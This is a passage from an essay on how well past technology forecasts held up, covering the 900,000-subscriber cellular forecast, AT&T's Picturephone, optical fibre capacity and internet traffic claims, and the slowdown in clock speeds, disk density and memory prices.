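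Some of the texts were also meant to win support. McCarthy opened his paper by remarking that visionaries had often proposed home terminals. In 2000 he admitted that he had been the main visionary and had vaguely hoped to create a bandwagon effect by suggesting there were many others.

So the ARPANET is not independent confirmation of what Licklider and Taylor wrote about it. But their influence can't explain the whole outcome. ARPA could fund working prototypes and train researchers, but it could not make millions of families buy a computer. Licklider and Taylor put much of their money into time-sharing, which the personal computer overtook. General Electric also invested heavily in time-sharing, and the world of computer utilities its managers expected did not arrive. The first cheap home computers used microprocessors, which Intel had developed for a calculator.

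The choice of texts is a more serious problem, because historians remember Licklider, Engelbart and Kay for describing something that later computers resembled. Few people now read the General Electric managers' plans or Ware's warning about retraining, although these also came from informed people close to the industry. A fair estimate of how often such visions came true would start with everything experts published at the time. Kahn and Wiener's list is closer to such a sample because they fixed it in advance, and it did well on computers. Moore's 1965 article, which mentioned home computers in passing, is further evidence from outside the work of Licklider, Engelbart and Kay.

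These texts are therefore weak evidence that experts in general could foresee how people would use computers, but better evidence that a group with money could exploit a known trend. The Alto's builders relied on falling chip prices, which anyone could have looked up. The makers of supersonic airliners also built what they had forecast, but they had no reason to expect the cost of a flight to halve every two years.

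## Market forecasts for mobile phones, computers and the Picturephone

Few of the researchers who imagined personal computers predicted how many people would buy one. Companies that had to build factories or networks needed such forecasts, and the most famous one is about mobile phones. As the story is usually told, AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, asked the consulting firm McKinsey in 1980 how many people would use cellular phones in 2000. McKinsey predicted about 900,000, and AT&T gave up the business. The United States had about 109 million subscribers at the end of 2000, about 120 times the forecast.

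AT&T did give up cellular, and the low estimate did circulate. But it is unclear who produced it, and AT&T soon had much higher estimates of its own.

### Where the 900,000 came from

Early mobile phone systems covered a whole city from one powerful transmitter, so a radio channel could carry only one call at a time across an area tens of miles wide. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* explains how AT&T's engineers got around this limit by dividing the area into small cells with weak transmitters, so that callers a few miles apart could use the same channel. AT&T described such a system to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 1971, but the commission did not clear the way for commercial service until 1982.

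The earliest readily traceable account of the forecast dates from August 1993, when AT&T was buying its way back into the cellular business. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* reported that a consultant's study in the early 1980s had predicted 900,000 subscribers nationwide by 2000, and had "apparently" persuaded AT&T's executives to play down cellular. The newspaper did not name the consultant. About a year later, the marketing scholars Sheth and Sisodia attributed the same nationwide figure to AT&T's Bell Labs. Covell's *AT&T Wireless Services, Inc*, a company history from the early 2000s, gives a third version, in which the regional cable television operator Craig McCaw found the projection in 1981 in a document AT&T had filed with the FCC.

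An October 1999 article in The Economist named McKinsey and described the forecast as worldwide. Later retellings, such as *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* in the newsletter So What?, repeat both details.

These accounts could all be partly true, since AT&T might have commissioned a study and then filed its result. McKinsey's authorship is plausible but unproven, though, and nobody seems to have published the study. The version that describes a worldwide forecast is probably a mistake, because both accounts from the early 1990s limit the forecast to the United States. A worldwide forecast would also have been much further off, since the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, expected more than half a billion mobile users worldwide by the end of 1999.

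AT&T can't have held to the figure of 900,000 for long. Before the first commercial system opened in Chicago in October 1983, Time reported that AT&T alone expected to sign up 1.5 million customers by 1990. The company had been running a trial in Chicago with 2,000 paying customers, and Davis writes that the results led to a standard estimate of 2 percent of the population, or about 4.6 million people. In *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (April 1981), the FCC commissioner said the trial had shown demand to be "substantially greater than previously anticipated". Perhaps the 900,000 was the earlier estimate.

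It is also unclear whether the forecast made AT&T give up cellular. In January 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. According to Gregson's *Breaking Ma Bell*, the settlement did not mention cellular. When a reporter asked who would get it, AT&T's executives conferred and answered that it would go to the local companies. One AT&T lawyer recalled that nobody thought cellular had a future. Others believed that AT&T wanted to keep it but expected the government to refuse.

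McCaw saw the same forecast as a reason to buy licences. Covell reports that they then cost about $4.50 for each resident of the area they covered, and that McCaw used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend against them. Although the forecast was 120 times too low, a rough calculation shows that it was still high enough to justify entering the business. At $4.50 per resident, one licence in every American market would have cost about $1 billion. If two companies had shared 900,000 customers equally, and each customer had paid the 1985 average of $197 a month, each company would have taken in about $1.1 billion a year. By 1989 McCaw was paying $350 per resident.

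### An error of 27 percent a year

A 120-fold miss sounds like a complete failure of judgement, but it built up over twenty years. The average error in yearly growth is

(109 million / 0.9 million)^(1/20) − 1 ≈ 0.27,

or 27 percent. In other words, the forecast would have come true if the number of subscribers had been multiplied each year by a factor 1.27 times smaller than the real one. That is still a large error. A forecaster who made the same one about chips would have expected the number of components to double every six and a half years instead of every two.

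By the year-end counts of the industry's trade association, the United States had 1.2 million subscribers in 1987, 16 million in 1993, 69 million in 1998 and 109 million in 2000. (Some histories give 97 million for 2000, which was the June count.)

Several other forecasts have a clearer origin. In early 1984 Donald Porter, the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted that the American market would grow to "over 2 million subscribers by the end of this century". According to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008), which quotes him, this seemed boastful at the time. That summer, Leinster's Fortune article *Mobile phones* (1984) predicted nearly a million subscribers by 1990. Around 1991, Tech Monitor reported that the telephone company GTE forecast about 40 million for 2000. RCR Wireless News' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999) reports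 that analysts in 1993 joked about the early forecasts while predicting only 25 million subscribers for 1997. In 1995 the consulting firm EMCI expected 80 million users by 2000, including those of newer digital services, according to RCR Wireless News' *60 MILLION PLUS PEOPLE WILL SUBSCRIBE TO CELLULAR BY 2000, EMCI PREDICTS*.

| Forecast | Year made | Target year | Predicted | Actual | Error in yearly growth |
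|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributed to AT&T or McKinsey | 1980 | 2000 | 0.9 million | 109 million | 27% |
| Porter | 1984 | 2000 | 2 million | 109 million | 28% |
| Fortune | 1984 | 1990 | 1 million | 5.3 million | 32% |
| GTE | about 1991 | 2000 | 40 million | 109 million | 12% |
| Analysts | 1993 | 1997 | 25 million | 55 million | 22% |
| EMCI | 1995 | 2000 | 80 million | 109 million | 6% |

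Measured this way, the famous forecast was no worse than others of its time. It looks worse because its error built up over more years. The Fortune forecast was also a deliberate minimum, since Leinster assumed that prices would not fall while calling this unlikely.

European forecasters also underestimated demand for mobile phones. The ITU collected predictions from the trade press of 1991 and 1992, in which three firms expected between 11.5 and 20 million European subscribers by 2000. Europe had more than 19 million by mid-1995. Another firm expected the market to grow by 15 percent a year, but the worldwide market grew by almost 49 percent a year between 1991 and 1995.

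### Why the forecasts were too low

AT&T thought of cellular as a better telephone for moving vehicles, according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025). The first phones suited that idea. IEEE-USA InSight lists them at $2,500 for a car phone and $4,000 for a portable one, excluding call charges. If phones had remained expensive, heavy devices bolted into cars, a forecast of one or two million users might have been about right.

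But a cellular phone is mostly electronics, and forecasters knew that the cost of chips was falling steeply. If the price of a $4,000 portable halved every two years, it would reach $125 after ten. Sheth and Sisodia report that the cheapest portables cost less than $100 by about 1994, and that many operators gave them away to attract subscribers. These prices overstate the fall in manufacturing cost, because operators were spending about $500 to win each new customer. The phones also shrank, and by early 1990 Motorola had introduced one that weighed 10 ounces (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

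Monthly bills fell more slowly, from an average of $197 in 1985 to about $70 in the mid-1990s. Including the phone, a new customer paid around $4,900 in the first year with a car phone in 1985, and around $940 with a cheap portable ten years later. The lower price of the phone accounts for about 60 percent of the difference. Business customers bought 71 percent of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users.

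Martin Cooper, who led Motorola's early work on the portable phone, told RCR Wireless News that he had predicted portables would make up more than half of cellular phones within five years of the commercial launch. He remembered people laughing, and said portables reached that share even sooner. According to IEEE's history, however, most cellular phones were car phones until the mid-1990s. Cooper was right that portables would overtake car phones but, on that evidence, his date was several years too early.

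Low expectations also affected engineering advice. In *Rural Land Mobile Radio Market Assessment and Satellite and Terrestrial System Concepts*, a paper for NASA, Stevenson and Provencher (1984) expected most major metropolitan areas to have cellular service by the end of the century. They also summarized a General Electric study, which found that towers could pay for themselves only where there were at least 0.2 subscribers per square mile. General Electric therefore recommended satellites for rural areas. That threshold is easier to reach when more people can afford a phone. By June 1992, at least one cellular company was operating in each of the 734 markets into which the FCC had divided the country, including rural ones.

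Forecasters' failure to extend the trend in chip costs explains their early errors much better than their later ones. By 1993 everyone in the business had seen cheap portables, but the forecasts were still too low. In *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, a paper from the mid-1990s, the ITU analyst Kelly points to a second surge in growth that began in 1993 in almost every country. He attributes it to different causes in different places, including digital networks in Germany, new competitors and lower charges in the Philippines, and the sale of phones as ordinary consumer goods in Sweden. Kelly also notes that the number of users had boomed in Britain, Germany and Italy but remained modest in France. All four countries could buy the same chips, so forecasters could not have used the trend in chip costs to predict which of them would boom.

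### The Picturephone

AT&T made the opposite mistake with the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen. The company showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in New York, Washington and Chicago. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, and few people made one, but AT&T remained confident. In 1969 Julius Molnar, a senior executive at Bell Labs, compared the Picturephone with Bell's invention of the telephone and called it "an opportunity of equal magnitude". AT&T expected to have 100,000 sets in use by 1975 and a million by 1980.

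Commercial Picturephone service for offices began in Pittsburgh in the summer of 1970, with 38 sets at eight companies. Each set cost $160 a month, which included only half an hour of calls. AT&T then extended the service to Chicago, but the number of sets peaked at about 450 in early 1973. The forecast for 1975 was more than 200 times that peak.

The Picturephone's price of $160 a month was part of the problem. That was about $440 in 1985 prices, more than twice the average cellular bill that year. Moving pictures were also expensive to send, because one digital Picturephone signal took up as much capacity on a long-distance line as 96 ordinary calls. Cheaper chips could reduce the cost of the set, but they could not by themselves make the lines cheap.

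The Picturephone was also of little use until other people had one. A customer in Pittsburgh could see at most the users of 37 other sets, most of whom worked for a few companies. By contrast, the first owner of a cellular phone could call every telephone in the country. AT&T could have recognized this difference in 1970 without knowing future prices. Video calls became common decades later, when people could make them on computers and phones they had already bought for other reasons. AT&T was right that people would use video calls, but wrong about the date, the price and the market.

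### Were computers underestimated?

Schnaars and Carvalho's study found that experts failed to foresee the market for computers only before 1950, which counts against the common view that computers are the classic case of such a failure. But the predictions they examined stop in 1964, several years before the first microprocessor, so the study cannot show whether anyone foresaw the size of the market for home computers. Expecting computers to become important is also easier than predicting how many people will buy one.

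Quotations that seem to show that forecasters underestimated demand are unreliable. No record from the time shows that Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The remark may come from a 1953 shareholders' meeting, where his son, Thomas Watson Jr., said that IBM had expected five orders from a sales trip for one new machine and had received eighteen. That forecast covered only about twenty possible customers for a computer that rented for at least $12,000 a month, and the actual orders were less than four times the number forecast.

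Ken Olsen, founder of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, is supposed to have told a meeting of futurists in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home. The usual source is David Ahl, a former employee, who recalled the remark some years later. Olsen did not deny it, but said he had meant a central computer that would control the household, adjusting the lights and choosing the meals. This is believable, since Kahn and Wiener had predicted home computers of that kind ten years earlier. Digital's conduct is better evidence of its attitude to personal computers than the quotation is. The company turned down Ahl's proposal for a small personal computer in 1974 and did not seriously enter that market until 1982.

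### What a low sales forecast can prove

Someone who extended the trend in chip costs in 1984 could have predicted a portable phone for little more than $100 ten years later, and would have been nearly right. Predicting 109 million subscribers would also have required knowing how strongly sales respond to price, how many companies governments would license and what calls would cost. The low forecasts are good evidence against assuming that an electronic product will keep its present price and size, but they do not show that extending a technical trend predicts sales, because most of the forecasters did not try it.

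These forecasts are also a biased sample. Writers repeat the 900,000 forecast because mobile phones succeeded, and the ITU published its list of forecasts under the heading "Getting it wrong". A list drawn up around the Picturephone would suggest that telephone companies always expect too much, as would the record of Iridium, a satellite phone company backed by Motorola that launched service in November 1998 and filed for bankruptcy nine months later, in the middle of the mobile boom. Some bold forecasts for mobile phones were right. In March 1990, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that some analysts expected portable phones to become as common within a decade as video recorders and microwave ovens.

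Waiting lists were one useful piece of evidence for comparing the two AT&T products before they went on sale. Time reported that about 50,000 Americans were on waiting lists for the old mobile phones, and that the wait was ten years in New York, where the telephone company had only 700 of them. The Picturephone booths had no such queue.

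## Optical fibre capacity and the growth of internet traffic

The cost of long-distance lines held back both time-sharing and the Picturephone. Cheaper chips alone could not bring that cost down, but optical fibre eventually did. The capacity of a single fibre has grown about as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, and for nearly as long. In the late 1990s, however, investors relied on a greatly overestimated growth rate for internet traffic, and the telecommunications industry built far more capacity than anyone needed.

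### Glass clear enough for a kilometre

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass with a core whose refractive index is slightly higher than that of the surrounding glass. Light that strikes the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core, so it follows the strand around bends. A laser at one end sends pulses, and a detector at the other turns them back into bits.

In the mid-1960s glass was far too cloudy to carry light signals over long distances. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB cuts the light to a tenth. The clearest glass then lost 200 dB per kilometre, according to Charles Kao's Nobel lecture, *Sand from Centuries Past* (2009), so only one percent of the light would survive 100 metres. In *Dielectric-fibre surface waveguides for optical frequencies* (1966), Kao and George Hockham, who worked at a telecommunications laboratory in Britain, attributed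 the loss to impurities, mainly iron. They expected it to fall to about 20 dB per kilometre if glassmakers could reduce the iron to one part per million, so that one percent of the light would survive a full kilometre. They calculated that scattering by the glass itself, which purification can't remove, might account for as little as 1 dB per kilometre.

Kao and Hockham had estimated what physics would allow and identified what stood in the way, but few people were convinced. Telephone companies were investing heavily in hollow metal pipes that guided very short radio waves, and Bell Labs did not start a fibre programme until 1969. Kao's group meanwhile had to measure loss in samples about 20 centimetres long, which at the target rate would lose only a thousandth of the light. They found a commercial silica glass that lost just 5 dB per kilometre. By 1970 the American glassmaker Corning had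 drawn a fibre that lost 17 dB per kilometre, meeting the target within four years. Two years later it had cut the loss to 4 dB.

The best fibres now lose about 0.15 dB per kilometre, so light travels some 130 kilometres before its power falls to one percent. The forecast of capacity was even more cautious. A January 1966 press release, reproduced in Optical Fibre History's *How the fibre communications revolution began*, forecast a capacity of one gigahertz, enough for about 200 television channels. Kao said in 2009 that fibres had a hundredth of the loss and 100,000 times the bandwidth he and Hockham had forecast, and called their proposal "too conservative".

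### How one strand came to carry more

AT&T's first commercial system, demonstrated in Chicago in 1977, sent 45 megabits a second through each fibre. The fibres' wide cores let light take paths of different lengths, which blurred the pulses, and equipment every 6.5 kilometres had to convert the light into an electrical signal and back. Single-mode fibre, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path, removed much of the blurring. It needed semiconductor lasers that could send light into the narrow core and run for years without liquid-nitrogen cooling.

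The optical amplifier followed in the late 1980s. It is a length of fibre containing erbium, which a separate laser energizes so that passing light grows stronger. One amplifier can boost dozens of wavelengths at once, whereas older equipment had to handle each signal separately. That made it worthwhile to send many wavelengths down the same fibre, each carrying its own data.

Coherent detection increased the amount of data each wavelength could carry. The receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser to measure the wave's phase as well as its strength. With 16 distinguishable combinations of phase and strength, each symbol carries 4 bits, and with 256 it carries 8. Sending separate signals in the light's two polarizations doubles this. Researchers had nearly commercialized coherent detection in the 1980s, but it became practical only when fast digital chips could correct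 distortions in the signal, so this advance in fibre depended on advances in transistors.

| Year | Commercial technology | Capacity of one fibre | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Wide-core fibre | 45 megabits a second | – |
| 1986 | Single-mode fibre, two wavelengths | 3.4 gigabits a second | 1.4 years |
| 2009 | Amplifiers, 80 wavelengths | 3.2 terabits a second | 2.3 years |
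| 2016 | Coherent detection | 70 terabits a second | 1.6 years |

Most of these figures come from a review by the optical engineer Peter Winzer. Over the 39 years, capacity doubled every 1.9 years on average, close to Moore's two-year rate for chips. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) gives a faster rate for laboratory records, with tenfold growth every four years for forty years. This seems too high for the whole period, because it would have turned 45 megabits a second in 1977 into 45 petabits (45,000 terabits) a second by 2013, about twice the highest rate in any of the experiments described below.

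People close to the field also underestimated the capacity of optical fibre. Kao recalled a 1982–85 project that aimed for a terabit a second, a thousand times the state of the art and a goal widely thought impossible. Laboratories reached that rate in 1996.

### The limit of a single core

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every communication channel has a maximum rate for sending data without error. For a channel with simple random noise, the limit is

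C = W × log₂(1 + S/N),

where C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth in hertz (the range of frequencies the signal uses), and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise power. Mitra and Stark, in *Nonlinear limits to the information capacity of optical fiber communications*, applied this to fibre. Glass is clear enough over about 50 terahertz. If the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, each hertz carries log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits a second, and the whole range carries some 330 terabits. Using both polarizations would double that.

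Capacity grows with the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, so carrying twice as many bits per hertz would require a signal about 10,200 times as strong as the noise, instead of 100 times. Winzer calculated that doubling the data rate through clearer glass alone would require reducing loss to about 0.0005 dB per kilometre, 1/300 of the loss in the best fibres.

Raising the laser power doesn't work either, because intense light slightly changes the refractive index of the glass, and the signal on each wavelength then disturbs the others. Mitra and Stark showed that this disturbance grows as the cube of the power, so beyond some point a stronger signal carries less data. The table uses a simple model in which the amplifiers add 1 unit of noise and a signal of power P adds another P³/1,000,000.

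| Signal power | Total noise | Bits per second per hertz | Without the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 200 | 9 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

In 2013 Richardson and colleagues put the limit of a standard fibre at about 100 terabits a second, assuming roughly 10 terahertz of bandwidth (the range that erbium amplifiers cover) and 10 bits per second per hertz. *World Record* (2026), an announcement by the Japanese government laboratory NICT, reports that NICT and its partners sent an estimated 450 terabits a second through 39 kilometres of fibre already installed under London. They exceeded the 2013 limit by using 42.4 terahertz of bandwidth. Each hertz carried 10.6 bits a second, close to what Richardson and colleagues had assumed, and the 2024 record of 402 terabits a second works out at 10.7. Recent records have therefore come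 from adding wavelengths. Engineers can still add more, but *423.7 + 426.5 Tb/s GMI Bi-Directional HCF Transmission* (2026) describes the clear range of ordinary fibre as nearly exhausted.

The extra wavelengths also need amplifiers that are less efficient. *Ultra-Wideband Transmission Systems From an Energy Perspective* (2026) estimates that using these wavelengths over 1,000 kilometres would triple a fibre's capacity but raise the energy used per bit by 48 percent, whereas shrinking transistors reduced the energy each one used.

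Further large gains in capacity therefore require more paths for the light, either in separate fibres or in several cores inside one fibre. Some experimental fibres also use several modes, which are distinct patterns in which light can travel along the same core.

| Year | Fibre | Distance | Total capacity | Average per path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 cores, 3 modes in each | 13 km | 22.9 petabits a second | 201 terabits |
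| 2025 | 19 cores | 1,808 km | 1.02 petabits a second | 54 terabits |
| 2026 | 24 cores | 10.3 km | 3.2 petabits a second | 133 terabits |

The first two results come from NICT's *World Record Optical Fiber Transmission Capacity Doubles to 22.9 Petabits per Second* (2023) and *World Record Achieved in Transmission Capacity and Distance* (2025). The third comes from a Chinese experiment reported by 周 (2026) in *我国团队创造世界最大单纤双向实时光传输容量纪录*. Its total includes traffic in both directions, and, unlike in the other two, the data was decoded in real time. The totals in the table are large because there are many paths, none of which carries more than a single-core fibre can.

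Adding fibre strands hardly lowers the cost per bit, because ten strands need ten sets of equipment, whereas dozens of wavelengths on one strand can share an amplifier. Multicore fibre would help only if manufacturers could combine the lasers, amplifiers and receivers for many cores into shared parts. Winzer compares this use of parallel strands and cores with the shift to several processors on one chip around 2005, when designers could no longer raise clock speeds.

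### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

While fibre capacity was growing at its fastest, people in the industry were saying that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days or so, or, most commonly, "every three months". Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, cited a doubling every three or four months to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not keep up with demand.

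Traffic did grow at that rate for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the internet's main American links, or backbone, and anyone could look up how much traffic they carried. Commercial operators then took over and most kept their figures private, so the public record ended just before the spurt. People went on quoting the 1995–96 growth rate for years.

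In *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, used the evidence still available to estimate that traffic was growing by about 100 percent a year. Odlyzko later conceded that much of the evidence was circumstantial, and he used "doubling" loosely, for annual growth anywhere between 70 and 150 percent. One of the best records came from the Swiss academic network, whose traffic from the United States grew by 88 percent a year between May 1996 and February 2001. When the network tripled the capacity of that congested link in late 1998, traffic growth sped up only slightly and briefly. Some other analysts found faster growth. The consulting firm RHK estimated 200 percent a year, and one series for the largest American carriers showed traffic doubling every six months.

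| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Multiple of yearly doubling after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16-fold | 4,096-fold | 512 |
| 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 1,980-fold | about 250 |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 64-fold | 8 |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 8-fold | 1 |

A company that built enough capacity for traffic to double every hundred days for three years would have about 250 times what it needed at the end of that period if traffic had doubled only once a year. At that yearly rate, the network would take another eight years to fill. Even at the highest measured growth rate, the company would have about 30 times the capacity it needed after three years.

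Public data were enough to show that internet traffic had not been doubling every three months, as claimed. Odlyzko started from the 15 terabytes a month that the backbone carried at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months for six years would have multiplied this by almost 17 million. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would be about 1.5 megabits a second each, day and night. Most users had modems that ran at 28 kilobits a second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

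### The glut and the crash

Crowe's conclusion followed from his premise. According to Winzer, commercial systems doubled their capacity every year for about five years in the late 1990s, while the total length of installed fibre grew by 30 percent a year. If carriers had put the newest equipment on every strand, capacity would have risen 2.6-fold a year. That is far too slow for traffic that grows more than twelvefold a year. Over five years, however, it would have increased capacity 119-fold, compared with a 32-fold increase in traffic that doubled yearly. The improvement in fibre technology therefore made the surplus worse.

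In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko date the telecommunications crash to 2000, when investors realized that the capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded traffic. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, and the carrier WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002, though WorldCom had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

Digging the trench and buying the right of way cost much more than the glass, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, so it made sense to bury cables with up to 432 strands and leave most of them dark. The same article cites an analyst's estimate that only 10 percent of the available wavelengths were in use even on the fibres that carried traffic, which is stronger evidence of overbuilding than the unused strands. The surplus eventually disappeared. Single systems installed early in the decade could carry about as much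 as the whole network's traffic, according to *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, but by about 2010 they were filling up.

Forecasts of mobile phone sales had been far too low, but those of internet traffic were too high, even though traffic was growing rapidly. The traffic claim rested on little more than a year of exceptional growth, and few outsiders could check whether that growth had continued. Moore's starting data were also thin, but they covered six years, and competitors could count the components on each new chip. At growth rates as high as those claimed for traffic, even a correct extrapolation from the wrong starting rate produces an enormous error within three years.

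### Slower growth since

Traffic has grown more slowly since then. In 2016 Ellis, Mac Suibhne and colleagues wrote in *Communication networks beyond the capacity crunch* that communication capacity had grown by about 40 percent a year over the previous twenty years. Carriers still publish little about traffic, but its growth appears to have fallen from about 60 percent a year around 2010 to about 25 percent in 2019, and has probably fallen further since.

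Slower traffic growth has given engineers more time to deal with the capacity limit of a single core. At 25 percent a year, traffic takes about ten years to grow tenfold, compared with a little over three years in the late 1990s. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (2017) predicted that networks would need systems carrying a petabit a second by 2024. Such a system could use several fibres, but sending a petabit a second through a single fibre was still a laboratory achievement in 2026.

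## Computing trends that stalled

Growth in internet traffic slowed after 2000, and so did other exponential trends in computing. Processor clock speeds almost stopped rising around 2004, and over the following decade disk density, memory prices and the cost of a transistor all improved more slowly than before. Computers kept getting more powerful, but increasingly because manufacturers used many processors in parallel.

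### Clock speed

A processor's clock sends out regular pulses that time the work of its circuits, so a faster clock means more steps per second. In 1989 Intel engineers extrapolated from twenty years of data and forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at over 250 megahertz. They were nearly right about the transistors, but the Pentium 4, released in late 2000, ran at 1.5 gigahertz, six times the forecast speed.

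In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive who had helped write the 1989 forecast, calculated that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, or 48 percent a year. He attributed a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and a factor of 4 to processor design, and he predicted speeds of 20 to 30 gigahertz in 2010. Intel had already announced that it would build 10-gigahertz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). Gelsinger also claimed that the Pentium 4 design itself could reach 10 gigahertz (Route Fifty, 2002, *Intel exec*).

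These forecasts were more cautious than a plain extrapolation, in which another 50-fold rise would have taken the Pentium 4 to 75 gigahertz by 2010. A 13-fold rise, from manufacturing improvements alone, would have taken it to about 20 gigahertz, the lower end of Gelsinger's range. His paper also warned that power consumption would become prohibitive if chips kept growing and speeding up as before.

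Intel hit that problem within three years. In 2004 it scrapped Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, apparently because of power consumption (R&D World, *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*). In October it also cancelled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and moved resources to chips with two processors (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). The fastest remaining model ran at 3.8 gigahertz. The cancellation ended a 25-year run in which Intel's clock speeds had risen more than 750-fold (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*).

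The main cause was the leakage current that Dennard had warned about in 1974. In a typical transistor, lowering the turn-on voltage by 0.1 volts lets about ten times as much current leak through when the transistor is off. If shrinking the transistor by a factor of 1.4 lowered that voltage from 0.35 volts to 0.25, leakage would therefore grow about tenfold. The next shrink, to 0.18 volts, would multiply it by another five. Leakage had been too small to matter for decades, but it could not keep growing this fast for long.

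Chipmakers therefore stopped lowering the turn-on voltage. They then could not lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor becomes slow when the two voltages are close together. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, dates this change, which ended Dennard scaling, to the 130-nanometre process of the early 2000s. At a fixed voltage, a shrink by 1.4 reduces the energy of each switching event by a factor of only 1.4, instead of 2.7. If a chip then holds twice as many transistors and runs them 1.4 times as fast, it uses twice as much power in the same area.

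Designers had made matters worse by raising clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They split each instruction into more, shorter stages, as on an assembly line, so the clock could tick more often. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues report in *CPU DB* that Intel's 386 of 1985 had two stages and the last Pentium 4 had more than 30. They estimate that without such changes, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz. But the extra speed required more energy, and between 1985 and 2005 power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold.

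In late 2026 AMD's fastest desktop processors run at 5.7 gigahertz, as they have since 2022. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reports a leak suggesting that the next generation may pass 6 gigahertz. The increase from 3.8 to 5.7 gigahertz over 22 years is about 2 percent a year.

Growth in the speed of a single program slowed less sharply, because designers got more work out of each clock cycle and added faster memory close to the processor. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) found that performance grew more than 50 percent a year until about 2004. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) estimates a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004, but only a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years, or 21 percent a year. Performance has kept rising since. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark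 performance* (2025) fits a straight line to more than 9,000 test results from 2017 to 2024, so processors gained about the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage.

### Hard disk density

Hard disks store each bit by magnetizing a small area of a spinning disk. *Kryder's Law*, an August 2005 article in Scientific American, reports that engineers had raised the density from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956 to about 100 billion. Density grew fastest in the last fifteen years of that period, rising about a thousandfold, or close to 60 percent a year.

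Mark Kryder, the chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, expected disks to hold a trillion bits (a terabit) per square inch in "another six years or so", or about 2011. Seagate's newest drives held 110 billion, so his forecast required growth of about 44 percent a year. Kryder, like Gelsinger, had therefore allowed for some slowing. According to the Computer History Museum's *2015*, disks held a trillion bits per square inch in 2015, about four years later than Kryder expected. Growth since 2005 had averaged 25 percent a year.

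Heat was the obstacle for disks too, but in a different way than for processors. A disk's magnetic coating consists of tiny grains, and random thermal motion can flip a grain's magnetic direction if the energy needed to flip it is too low. That energy is proportional to the grain's volume, and the flip rate depends on it exponentially. If a stable grain needs 60 times the thermal energy k_B × T to flip, halving its volume makes accidental flips about ten trillion (e³⁰) times more frequent. Engineers can compensate with a material that is harder to magnetize, but then the write head may be too weak to record on it.

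Kryder already knew a likely solution, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which briefly heats a spot so that the head can magnetize it before it cools into a stable state. *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), a post on DSHR's Blog, lists the difficult transition to HAMR and the 2011 floods in Thailand, which closed disk factories, as recent disruptions to the trend. Seagate did not launch its main line of HAMR drives until January 2024. These stored about 3 terabytes per disk, at roughly 1.7 terabits per square inch. The 4-terabyte disks that followed store an estimated 2.3 terabits per square inch, so density has grown by only about 8 percent a year since 2015.

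Kryder's market forecast was less accurate. He expected hard drives to replace flash memory, which stores data in transistors, and the average American consumer to regularly use 10 to 20 disk drives within a few years. Instead, flash memory became the main storage in phones, cameras and music players.

### The price of memory

Computers keep the data they are working on in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. Alan Kay's price of one cent per bit in 1972 comes to about $86 million per gigabyte. By 2010 a gigabyte retailed for roughly $10. The price had halved about every 20 months for 38 years, slightly faster than the two-year halving the Alto's builders had relied on.

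By 2023 a gigabyte of memory still cost about $2, so the price had taken more than five years to halve. At the old rate it would have cost about four cents. A memory capacitor must hold enough charge for the chip to read it, so engineers could save area only by making capacitors taller and narrower, which became steadily harder. Only three large manufacturers were left, which also weakened the pressure to cut prices.

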